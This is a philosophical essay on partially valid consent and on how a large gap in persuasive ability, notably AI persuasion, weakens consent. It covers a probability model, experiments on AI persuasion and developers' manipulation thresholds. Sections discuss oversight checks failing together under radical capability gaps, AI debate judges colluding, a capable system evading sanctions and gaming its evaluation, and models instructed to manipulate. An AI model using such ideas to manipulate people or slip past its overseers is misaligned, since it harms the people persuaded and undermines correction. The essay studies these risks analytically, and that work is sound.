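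On both accounts, Omar may fell the tree if Nadia asks him to. The accounts differ when the shed is plainly more important to her, but she can't decide which loss would be worse and says yes anyway. Bajaj and Tomlin would let Omar go ahead because her interests give him a reason to. On Dougherty's account, he may not fell it because she hasn't asked for anything.

They also disagree about what Omar owes Nadia afterwards. Bajaj and Tomlin think he should regret wronging her. They argue that when a woman agreed to sex under threat of death, calling it fully consensual would be mistaken and insulting, even if her agreement and the need to save her life made it permissible.

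Dougherty agrees that a justified act can leave someone with a complaint. A man who is told he will be shot unless he kicks a bystander may be justified in kicking her, but he still owes her an apology and, where possible, compensation. He isn't entitled to shift the burden of his escape onto her. But Omar is acting for Nadia's own sake, and Dougherty is less inclined to find a wrong in such cases. A woman who kicks a colleague under the table to stop him falling asleep in front of their boss doesn't wrong him if he would have authorised the kick.

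Bajaj and Tomlin reply that we can wrong people while helping them. Alan promises a friend that he won't worry her parents while she is travelling. He learns that she is in serious danger and tells them, because they can help. He does the right thing for her but breaks his promise. This shows that a person can benefit from an act and still have a complaint about it. But the friend never released Alan from his promise, whereas Nadia told Omar to go ahead. Dougherty's verdict seems more natural for the pear tree, since Nadia could hardly demand an apology for something she asked for, while Bajaj and Tomlin's seems more natural for the threat of death.

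On their account, Nadia also can't spare Omar all guilt, even if she wants to. Renzo thinks that control over whether others wrong us is part of what makes consent valuable. Bajaj and Tomlin answer that she gains a different option, to permit the act while it still counts as a wrong. They add that a wish to control who wrongs us can't explain consent's power, because we could have that control only if consent already affected people's duties. The second answer is better, because the first would be little comfort to someone who wanted to let her neighbour off completely.

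### Degrees of consent in the law

Bell, in *Graduated consent in contract and tort law*, ranks consent by its form. Express consent justifies more than implied consent, which justifies more than hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked. Bell ranks refusals the same way. Bell imagines a woman in labour who has crossed out episiotomy, a cut to widen the vaginal opening, on the hospital's forms. Her doctor performs one anyway, judging that nothing else can save her life, and later argues that any reasonable patient would have agreed. Bell thinks the doctor would almost certainly be liable because her express refusal outweighs the implied and hypothetical consent in his favour.

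This scale measures the form of consent rather than the flaws that concern Dougherty. Nadia's consent ranks high because it is express, but the threat still weakens it. Bell does allow for other evidence. A customer's signature on a standard form counts in favour of enforcing the contract, and courts weigh it against evidence that she didn't agree to all the terms or wouldn't have. A very persuasive seller could get plenty of signatures, so form would be the least informative feature of the customers' consent.

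A related argument in criminal law is that a partly free decision may leave an act criminal but make it less harmful, so that it deserves a less serious label than the usual offence. A fully free decision, by contrast, can turn what would have been theft into a gift. The lesser label doesn't mean that the offender was partly justified. The proposal is closer to Dougherty's view than to Bajaj and Tomlin's, since flawed consent affects how bad the act was but never permits it. It applies mainly to rape, where a lesser label has an obvious danger, because offenders could benefit from having used pressure that stopped short of force.

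*Coercion and Consent* (2014) proposes a finer scale, on which consent varies with a person's discretion, options, information and competence. It defines consent as our inference about whether someone agrees, which risks confusing how sure we are that a person consented with how valid their consent is. Being 60 per cent sure that Nadia agreed freely is different from being certain that she agreed under a threat that left her consent only 60 per cent valid.

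### Whether a release can be partial

If valid consent must by definition release someone from a duty, Nadia's consent is invalid, because Omar still has a duty of strength 4. Kershnar (2020) gives a deeper version of this objection in *The Paradox of Consent*, arguing that valid consent eliminates a right, and that a person either has a right against someone or lacks it, so consent cannot partly eliminate one.

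One reply is to widen the definition. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, keeps the usual contrast between valid and invalid consent but adds in a note that the framework should allow for consent that makes a wrong less serious without making the act permissible. Bajaj and Tomlin insist that widening the definition is more than a change of wording, because their account and the standard one differ on whether Omar needs a further reason to act and whether he wrongs Nadia by acting.

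Kershnar's premise is also compatible with degrees of another kind. Whether Nadia has a right that Omar leave her tree alone may be a yes-or-no question, but how much it takes to outweigh that right is a matter of degree. A hiker may break into a stranger's cabin to shelter from a blizzard but not from drizzle, though the owner has a right against intruders in both cases. Flawed consent could leave Nadia's right in place but make it easier to outweigh. A defender of partial validity would then have to admit that partially valid consent doesn't release anyone in the strict sense, and that *V* measures an effect short of release.

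Kershnar thinks that the all-or-nothing premise leads to a paradox in which two people neither consent nor fail to consent to each other. He concludes that doctors, judges and others shouldn't treat consent as morally significant, except as evidence of what makes people's lives go better. Anyone who finds that conclusion harder to believe than partial consent has a reason to give up the premise.

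Degrees of validity don't explain every case of consent under threat. In one of Enoch's cases, a man hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened to beat him up. His consent looks entirely valid, and he owes the bodyguard the whole fee. Bajaj and Tomlin could reply that nobody coerced him *into hiring* the bodyguard, since the person who threatened him didn't want him protected. Enoch prefers to say that people consent to one thing rather than another, so the man validly consents to paying for protection rather than going without it. On this approach, some consent that looks partly valid may be fully valid consent to a narrower choice.

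### What the recipient needs to know

If consent can be partly valid, a surgeon's decision whether to operate is harder. She has to judge how strong her duty not to operate was, how far the patient's consent has weakened it, and whether the benefit of surgery outweighs what remains of it.

Bajaj and Tomlin hold that partially valid consent is never enough by itself to make an act permissible. This makes the decision harder still, because a person who relies on such consent always needs another reason.

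Even if consent is always either valid or invalid, as the standard picture holds, a recipient such as a surgeon may be unable to tell which it is. Dougherty grants that recipients have an interest in being morally free to act and may rely on someone's yes in good faith, but argues that consent is invalid if the person gives it because she believes, or merely suspects, that she would otherwise suffer an illegitimate penalty. This holds even if the recipient didn't cause the belief and doesn't know about it.

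Enoch cites an argument by Dempsey (2023) that the moral effects of consent come in degrees while its legal effects are all or nothing. The legal claim fits ownership well, since a buyer needs to know whether the bracelet is hers, but it fits other legal questions less well. Enoch notes that consent may also affect how much compensation someone owes, and a court can easily adjust that amount. Where even that leaves too much uncertainty, legislators can make a rule that voids consent between certain parties.

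### From threats to persuasion

Dougherty, like Bajaj and Tomlin, writes about coercion, so applying their views to cases where one party is far more persuasive extends them. Dougherty's 2020 essay sets aside offers of benefits that induce consent, and pressure that overwhelms people with emotion or drains their energy. A skilled persuader might use both without threatening anybody.

Whether the extension works depends on why coercion weakens consent. Bajaj and Tomlin describe coerced consent as less than a robust expression of the person's autonomous agency. If that is why it weakens consent, persuasion that bypasses someone's judgement should weaken consent too, and more skilful persuasion should weaken it further. *V* would then fall as the gap in persuasive ability grows.

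Dougherty argues instead that duress undermines consent because the person under duress has a legitimate complaint about how the other party obtained it. In one case, a customer tells a club owner that he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit, unless she lets him into the VIP area. In another, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. Her choice is equally constrained in both cases, but her consent is valid only in the first. On this account, as on Dougherty's account of disclosure, the persuader's methods would matter more than the size of the gap in capability.

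The way a person came to want something may also weaken their consent, and this is closer to persuasion than threats are. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament. The host sincerely wants others to have whatever they want, but only because a bullying family punished him whenever he sought anything for himself. Pettigrew thinks the guest wrongs the host by taking the ornament, though less than if the host had never offered it. In another example, a patient whose society taught him that only productive lives have value chooses a very risky operation so that he can keep working. No one threatens him, yet his consent seems less than fully effective.

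Not every outside influence weakens consent. Pettigrew contrasts these cases with Holt, who is unjustly pressured by society and a partner into having a child. Holt comes to value parenthood by attending closely to the child, and can later give fully effective consent to having another. According to Pettigrew, the difference depends on how much room an influence leaves for free agency and whether people have the resources to exercise that agency. Punishment leaves little room, and one-sided information takes away resources such as access to other ways of thinking.

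The same questions apply to a persuader. A persuader who exhausts a customer or plays on her fears leaves her little room to decide, and one who controls what she reads takes away her resources. Both can happen in degrees. But Pettigrew's examples involve strong social pressure caused by injustice, and a persuader may be far more able than his listener without treating her unjustly. Pettigrew leaves open whether pressure in a just society could have the same effect.

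The two accounts of partial validity also cover different relationships. A persuader usually wants the consent for himself, as the coercer does in a two-party case. Dougherty's Ameliorative View, on which weakened consent makes the wrong less grave but doesn't permit the act, fits this situation better. Bajaj and Tomlin's account better fits cases where one party persuades and another acts on the consent. If a persuasive adviser talks a patient into an operation, the surgeon is in roughly Omar's position.

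### Weak consent and large promises

Suppose the persuader could nevertheless use Bajaj and Tomlin's formula. An extremely persuasive adviser wants to invest Grace's savings. His duty not to touch them has a strength of 10. Her consent has a validity of only 0.1 because of how he obtained it, so it reduces the duty to 9. He promises her returns worth 9.5, so her barely valid consent is enough for the formula to permit the investment.

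Consent this weak makes a difference only when the benefit is between 9 and 10. If the benefit is below 9, the adviser may not act even with Grace's consent. If it is above 10, it outweighs the duty at full strength, so her consent adds nothing. In general, consent matters when the benefit is between *D*(1 − *V*) and *D*, a range that shrinks as *V* falls. Anyone who lets benefits override duties faces the problem that a large enough benefit can outweigh even a refusal, whether or not they think consent has degrees.

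A promised benefit of 9.5 may also be worth less than 9.5. If the returns have a 60 per cent chance of appearing and are otherwise zero, their expected value is 5.7, well short of 9. Bajaj and Tomlin require a compelling reason that is independent of the consent. An adviser's own forecast is a weak basis for such a reason, since he may have used the same forecast to win Grace's agreement and she may have no way to check it.

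The adviser also caused the flaw that he now wants to discount. Bajaj and Tomlin give no weight to consent that a coercer obtains for himself, and a similar rule for wrongful persuasion would set *V* at 0 and return the duty to 10. This reply works only if the adviser did something wrong, so it doesn't help Grace if he was merely much better at persuading her than she was at resisting.

Moderately weakened consent is the harder case. At a validity of 0.6, the range runs from 4 to 10, and an adviser who can predict Grace's answers can look for proposals in that range that she will accept. The benefits might be real and each proposal permissible, yet he would still wrong her a little each time. Dougherty's Ameliorative View blocks this strategy because flawed consent would never give him permission. Bajaj and Tomlin could block it by limiting their account to third parties, as they do for coercion,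 but the adviser could then have someone else do the persuading.

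## How a gradual loss can end in a sudden failure

An adviser who can predict Grace's answers can find the words that will get her to agree to an investment, without damaging her judgement. As he gets better at this, her agreement becomes weaker evidence that the investment is good for her. This decline can be gradual and still reach a point where nobody should rely on her agreement.

### Agreement as evidence

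This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that half of the investments the adviser could propose are good for Grace and half are bad. When he describes them honestly, without tailoring the description to her, she has a 20% chance of accepting a good one and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. She is therefore four times as likely to accept a good investment as a bad one. This ratio is the likelihood ratio of her yes, and it measures how strongly her yes supports the view that the investment is good. Since good and bad investments are equally likely to be proposed, one that she accepts has an 80% chance of being good.

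Now suppose the adviser has *n* different presentations, all accurate, and knows in advance which would persuade her. He only needs one that works. If each works with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so he gets a yes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Presentations (*n*) | Yes to a good investment | Yes to a bad investment | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted investment is good |
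|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 22.6% | 3.0 | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 40.1% | 2.2 | 69.0% |
| 21 | 99.1% | 65.9% | 1.50 | 60.0% |
| 22 | 99.3% | 67.6% | 1.47 | 59.5% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92.3% | 1.08 | 52.0% |

Grace's bank will release her savings only if it is at least 60% confident that the investment is good for her. If her yes is its only evidence, the bank can release the money when the adviser has 21 presentations but not when he has 22. Her yes is only slightly less informative at 22 than at 21, but the decision changes abruptly because the bank must either release the money or keep it.

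The failure also comes earlier when more is at stake. A bank that wanted 75% confidence could rely on Grace's yes at four presentations but not at five. This resembles the sliding scale for competence, except that Grace's ability stays the same.

As *n* grows, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and the chance that an accepted investment is good approaches 50%, the same as before she was asked. Her yes loses its value as evidence, but it doesn't become a sign that the investment is bad. The chance could still fall below 50% if the adviser noticed that he could now sell bad investments and began to propose more of them.

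Refusals become more informative as the number of presentations grows. With one presentation, an investment that Grace refuses still has a 46% chance of being good. With 22, the chance is about 2%, because one of them would almost certainly have worked if the investment were good. So others should take a refusal more seriously when the asker is more capable, although an asker who foresees a refusal may never ask.

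### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that the adviser predicts perfectly, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If he predicts perfectly half the time and picks a presentation at random otherwise, the break comes between 26 and 27 presentations instead of between 21 and 22. He could even do without prediction and try one presentation after another, as long as Grace keeps listening and the failed attempts don't put her off.

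*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* describes how a commercial system might combine prediction with repeated attempts to influence a user. The system would detect her reaction to each attempt and adjust its tactics before trying again. The company could record which tactics work on her, while she might believe that she was meeting a different character each time. It is unknown how many attempts (*n*) such a system would make.

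The assumption that the presentations work independently matters more. If Grace turns down a bad investment because she needs the money for next month's rent, rewording the offer probably won't change her mind. Suppose she has a firm reason like this to refuse 40% of bad investments, and her average chance of accepting a bad one from a single presentation is still 0.05. The adviser can then sell her at most 60% of the bad investments, however many presentations he has. An investment she accepts always has at least a 62.5% chance of being good, so the bank can always rely on her yes. With these numbers, the break disappears once she has firm reasons to refuse a third of the bad investments.

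So even if we know that an asker is very persuasive, we still need to know how often people have reasons that no presentation can overcome.

### Agreement as permission

Consent is more than evidence about what is good for someone. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) illustrates this with two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob has had a stroke and needs the tube to survive. He understands the operation's small risks and large benefits, and refuses it. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Suppose Carl's decision-maker respects his refusal because forcing the operation on him would do more harm than good.

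Both men get their way because it is what they want. But Carl's wish counts only as part of what is good for him, and someone else weighs it against his other interests. Bob's refusal is a demand, and it means his doctor may not act on the grounds of Bob's own good. Groll calls Bob's will "structurally decisive" and Carl's "substantially decisive".

According to Groll, a demand can give us a reason to comply even when we know that complying will do no good, whereas an expert's claim gives us no reason to believe it when we know it is false. Van Oosterum calls this kind of view the exclusionary strategy and counts Enoch among its other defenders.

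Groll's cases are refusals, but the point seems to apply to permission too. Grace is entitled to put her savings into a friend's hopeless theatre company simply because the money is hers. Her agreement is poor evidence that the investment will benefit her, but it can still be valid consent. The bank therefore loses its evidence between 21 and 22 presentations, but her consent need not become invalid there.

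Whether the loss of evidence also threatens Grace's authority depends on why she has that authority. Groll leaves open whether the practice of giving people such authority is ultimately justified by the good it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent describes a protection rationale, on which patients should decide because they usually judge their own good best and care about it more than their doctors do. If this is the only reason for Grace's authority, an adviser who makes her answers uninformative removes much of the case for letting her decide. Her authority survives if it rests instead on her body and property being hers. As the entry points out, though, competent patients may refuse treatment that many physicians agree they need, so protection is probably not the only reason patients have authority.

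In the model, Grace may also lose control of her money. With 50 presentations, the adviser gets a yes to nearly every good investment and to 92% of the bad ones, so what happens to the money depends mostly on what he proposes. If authority requires that her own choices make some difference, she may be losing that authority.

On Groll's account, if she lost it, her wishes, like Carl's, would become one consideration among others, and somebody else would weigh them. This change would be abrupt even if her control had declined gradually.

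### Checks that fail together

Grace's judgement is rarely the only safeguard. The adviser may have to disclose his fees and answer to a regulator, and he may lose his licence for misconduct. If one safeguard fails, another may still prevent a bad investment, but a wide enough gap in ability could make them all fail at once.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes an argument of this kind about government, not consent. Rost thinks theories of legitimate authority tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. A "bounded" asymmetry leaves this rough equality intact. For example, central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but they publish minutes, testify before the legislature and can lose their posts. A bank with opaque reasoning may still have to answer questions, and legislators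 can still replace its leaders. Each check can work without the others because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

Rost then imagines giving a defined role in government to a system far more capable than any human institution. Legislators might be unable to follow its reasoning or judge its testimony, and it might be able to evade their sanctions. Under this "radical" asymmetry, all three checks weaken together, because each depends on the legislators' ability to evaluate the system independently.

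If three checks each miss 20% of failures, and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of failures get past all three. If they always miss the same failures, 20% get through, 25 times as many. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together.

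This loss of protection is easy to overlook because each of the three checks, tested alone, still misses 20% of failures, whether or not they all miss the same ones. Only a test of all three together would reveal the loss.

The loss need not be sudden. If the three checks share a blind spot half the time and work independently otherwise, all three miss 10.4% of failures, about halfway between the two extremes. Rost treats the boundary between bounded and radical asymmetry as the point where overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to keep the checks working, "not as a sharp threshold." He also calls an asymmetry radical when it disables checks that work across smaller gaps, so the claim that checks fail under radical asymmetry is partly true by definition. His more substantial claim is that apparently separate checks depend on one ability and weaken together when it fails.

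The argument also applies to some of the conditions for valid consent. Disclosure protects Grace only if she, or someone helping her, can judge what the adviser discloses. The same ability helps her notice that she has misunderstood him or that he is manipulating her. If she loses that ability, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness may fail together. Her competence and signature don't depend on it in the same way, so she could still look like a capable adult who has read and signed everything.

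### Why patients can consent to surgery

Surgery is a good test of whether a wide gap in capability makes consent fail. *Knowledge Isn't Power* explains that informed consent arose mainly in medicine and research because people assumed the average person couldn't understand these fields without explanation. Even with an explanation, patients often understand only part of what they agree to, yet almost everyone accepts that they can consent to surgery.

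Consent to surgery may survive partly because a surgeon who knows far more than her patient about operations may still be no better than his sister at predicting which words will persuade him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, doctors' training also scarcely prepares them to know a patient's distinctive non-medical interests. In the model, such a surgeon might have only two or three ways to present the operation, and if the patient said yes, there would be a 77% to 79% chance that it was good for him. The surgical case therefore doesn't show that consent would survive an equally large gap in persuasion and prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that AI already has an advantage in persuasion.

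Second opinions may explain more. Suppose a surgeon has 50 presentations, so the patient's yes raises the chance that the operation is good only from 50% to 52%. If an independent surgeon who would approve 90% of good operations and 20% of bad ones also approves this one, the chance rises to 83%. It would have been 82% without the patient's yes, so almost all the evidence comes from the second surgeon. The patient's consent is still necessary because it gives permission.

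Most patients don't get a second opinion for every operation, but they benefit from licensing. If licensing keeps out bad surgeons and 90% of proposed operations are good, the chance that an accepted operation is good stays at about 91% even with 50 presentations. The patient's consent is still very weak evidence that the operation is good, but this matters less when most proposed operations are good.

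Track records help too. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but they or their families can often see whether she cured them. She could improve her figures slightly by turning away difficult patients, but other surgeons would know to look for that. Rost discusses a related idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that people may legitimately follow an authority whose reasoning they can't understand, provided this helps them act on reasons they already have. They only need to judge its record. Rost thinks this can work for central banks and health authorities. But a far more capable system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it.

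Second opinions, licensing and good records of results all require other people who understand surgery about as well as the surgeon does. This suggests that the gap in ability that matters is often the one between the surgeon and the most capable independent person on the patient's side. That gap is close to zero for most surgeons, even if the patient knows very little.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult's ability to convince a child to act against the child's interests. Other adults can step in to protect the child, but a system more capable than every human would have no human peers who could protect people from it.

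Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. A safety technique called debate similarly has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a human picks the winner. Dung and Mai worry that the human might eventually be unable to follow the arguments, just as gorillas couldn't reliably judge a debate between humans. They also warn that the two systems might collude.

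Even without collusion, AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The human annotators also disagreed about some of the sentences, so not every "error" was a clear mistake.

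Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that even unanimous agreement among ten AI judges is worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

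These studies measured shared errors in answering questions and judging responses, but didn't test whether models can protect a person from a persuasive asker. Still, they suggest that a patient who consults five AI systems gets much less than five independent opinions. Against an asker more capable than any human, he would need a checker that is about as capable as the asker and makes different mistakes.

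## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Researchers have compared AI with human persuaders, including professionals, in short written conversations. The most direct comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. They involved 6,923 online participants, 295 human persuaders and almost 19,000 conversations.

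### AI against expert persuaders

Three of the experiments dealt with political opinions. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. A website then paired them at random with an AI or human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of participants paired with a persuader and those of the control group, adjusted for each participant's initial rating.

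The human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. AI was more persuasive than every group. In the first two experiments, it moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. In the third, it faced 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more. AI outperformed the ordinary people and debaters on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

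The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still lost, and drew level only with an AI whose messages were about as short and slow as their own, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds. This limit cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants found the limited AI's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well their partner understood them fell about half as much. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and humans.

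AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more facts in the same time. The chat interface probably added to that advantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The experiments may overstate AI's lead over the people who ordinarily ask for consent. A surgeon, for example, can hand her patient a leaflet, and he may have trusted her for years, whereas the persuaders here were all strangers to the participants.

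The fourth experiment comes closest to consent because participants had something to give up. They talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. That is about 2.7 times as much, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 12.8 pence. About six more participants in every hundred gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave after talking to the AI also gave more.

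### What makes an AI more persuasive

Earlier and larger experiments examined where this ability comes from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They varied each model's size, its post-training (the training a developer adds after a model has learned from a large body of text), its instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

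| What changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | March 2025 version of GPT-4o against the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | With a reward model against without | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | With a reward model against without | 0.6 |
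| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" (both paraphrased) | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With information about the participant against without | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness grew fairly smoothly with scale, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, across models that spanned more than four orders of magnitude. At that rate, ten more points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Among commercial models, which their makers had all post-trained differently, scale had no reliable effect.

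Post-training can produce larger jumps in persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. So even if the underlying technology improves smoothly, someone who uses the same service every day could encounter a noticeably more persuasive model after an update and have no reason to suspect it.

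The reward model is also the closest match in these experiments to Grace's adviser, who picks whichever presentation will work on her. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies. The reward model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted how far each would move the participant's opinion, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But the gain of 2.3 points, or 0.6 for commercial models, was much smaller than one would expect if each reply were an independent chance to persuade someone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

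Personalisation helped even less. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on age, gender, party and similar details. No method added more than one point, so persuasive asymmetry owed little to predictive asymmetry in these experiments. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. A company that held years of someone's private messages would also know far more about them than a short questionnaire reveals.

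### Persuasion and accuracy

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate.

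The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to make more factual claims also makes more false ones. If so, a ban on false statements might barely reduce an AI's persuasiveness. Experiments that restrict an AI to true claims can test this directly.

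Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Someone who says she feels well informed after such a conversation may therefore be wrong, so her report is poor evidence that she understood what she agreed to.

### Null results

AI's advantage was much less consistent when Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model with the same kind of goal but no such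 instructions. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side, so the study measures the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided written arguments.

AI changed more opinions than the cards did on policy and investment. In the supplement task, only the model instructed to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did. The other model was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

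Actions were harder to influence than opinions. Each task ended with two chances to act, such as signing a petition or spending part of a bonus. AI made a statistically significant difference in only two of the six cases. People signed more petitions and put more bonus money into the investment they had chosen. In the supplement task, which most resembles a medical decision, neither model significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial supply or asked to see a health adviser.

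Manipulative tactics were also a poor guide to influence. In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. The two models were about equally effective at influencing people, but a regulator who judged voluntariness by counting these tactics would rate the first as far worse.

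### How long the effects last

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up for which the researchers invited all of its participants back in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on political opinions was much smaller but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. The researchers also gave people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, meaning they had not committed to the analysis in advance.

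Smaller experiments on moral views found effects after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that was larger at follow-up than straight after the conversation. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant after two outliers were removed. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that favoured moral rules with one that favoured the best overall consequences. The first chatbot's effect partly faded over two weeks, while the second's showed no significant decline. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which conversations with an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size after 14 days, which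 suggests that an AI can also strengthen the habits of mind that help people resist bad arguments.

Most people who use AI talk to it repeatedly, but researchers know much less about the effects of repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations in which participants discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, should help researchers study whether effects build up.

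How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the person has agreed to. A voter who changes her mind back within a month may lose nothing if there was no election in between, but a patient can't undo an operation when the surgeon's arguments stop seeming convincing. When an act is irreversible, the effect needs to last only until the person can no longer back out. Lasting effects pose a different danger, because they let a persuader shape someone's preferences months before asking for anything.

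### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

AI developers have tried to define a level of persuasive ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the critical level at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

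Google DeepMind tests new models for early signs of this ability. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn it if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, the company analyzes it more closely and plans safeguards, though it may simply raise the alert threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level. The paper by Akbulut and colleagues on their experiments explains the methods behind the manipulation results published with Gemini 3 Pro.

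Google DeepMind calls the critical level "exploratory" and warns that it may change considerably. The framework doesn't specify how large a change in belief counts as substantial. A single number would be hard to choose, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between politics, finance and health, and that results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. The company recommends fairly modest protection against theft for a model at this level, arguing that manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself.

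xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would address the risk through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

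Both levels are practical rules, like an age of majority. OpenAI's abandoned level is closer to a threshold for consent, because a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests could get them to agree to almost anything. Google DeepMind's level concerns harm to society, so a model well below it could still exploit one lonely customer. A well-advised hospital patient could also give a valid answer to an honest question from a model above that level.

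### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

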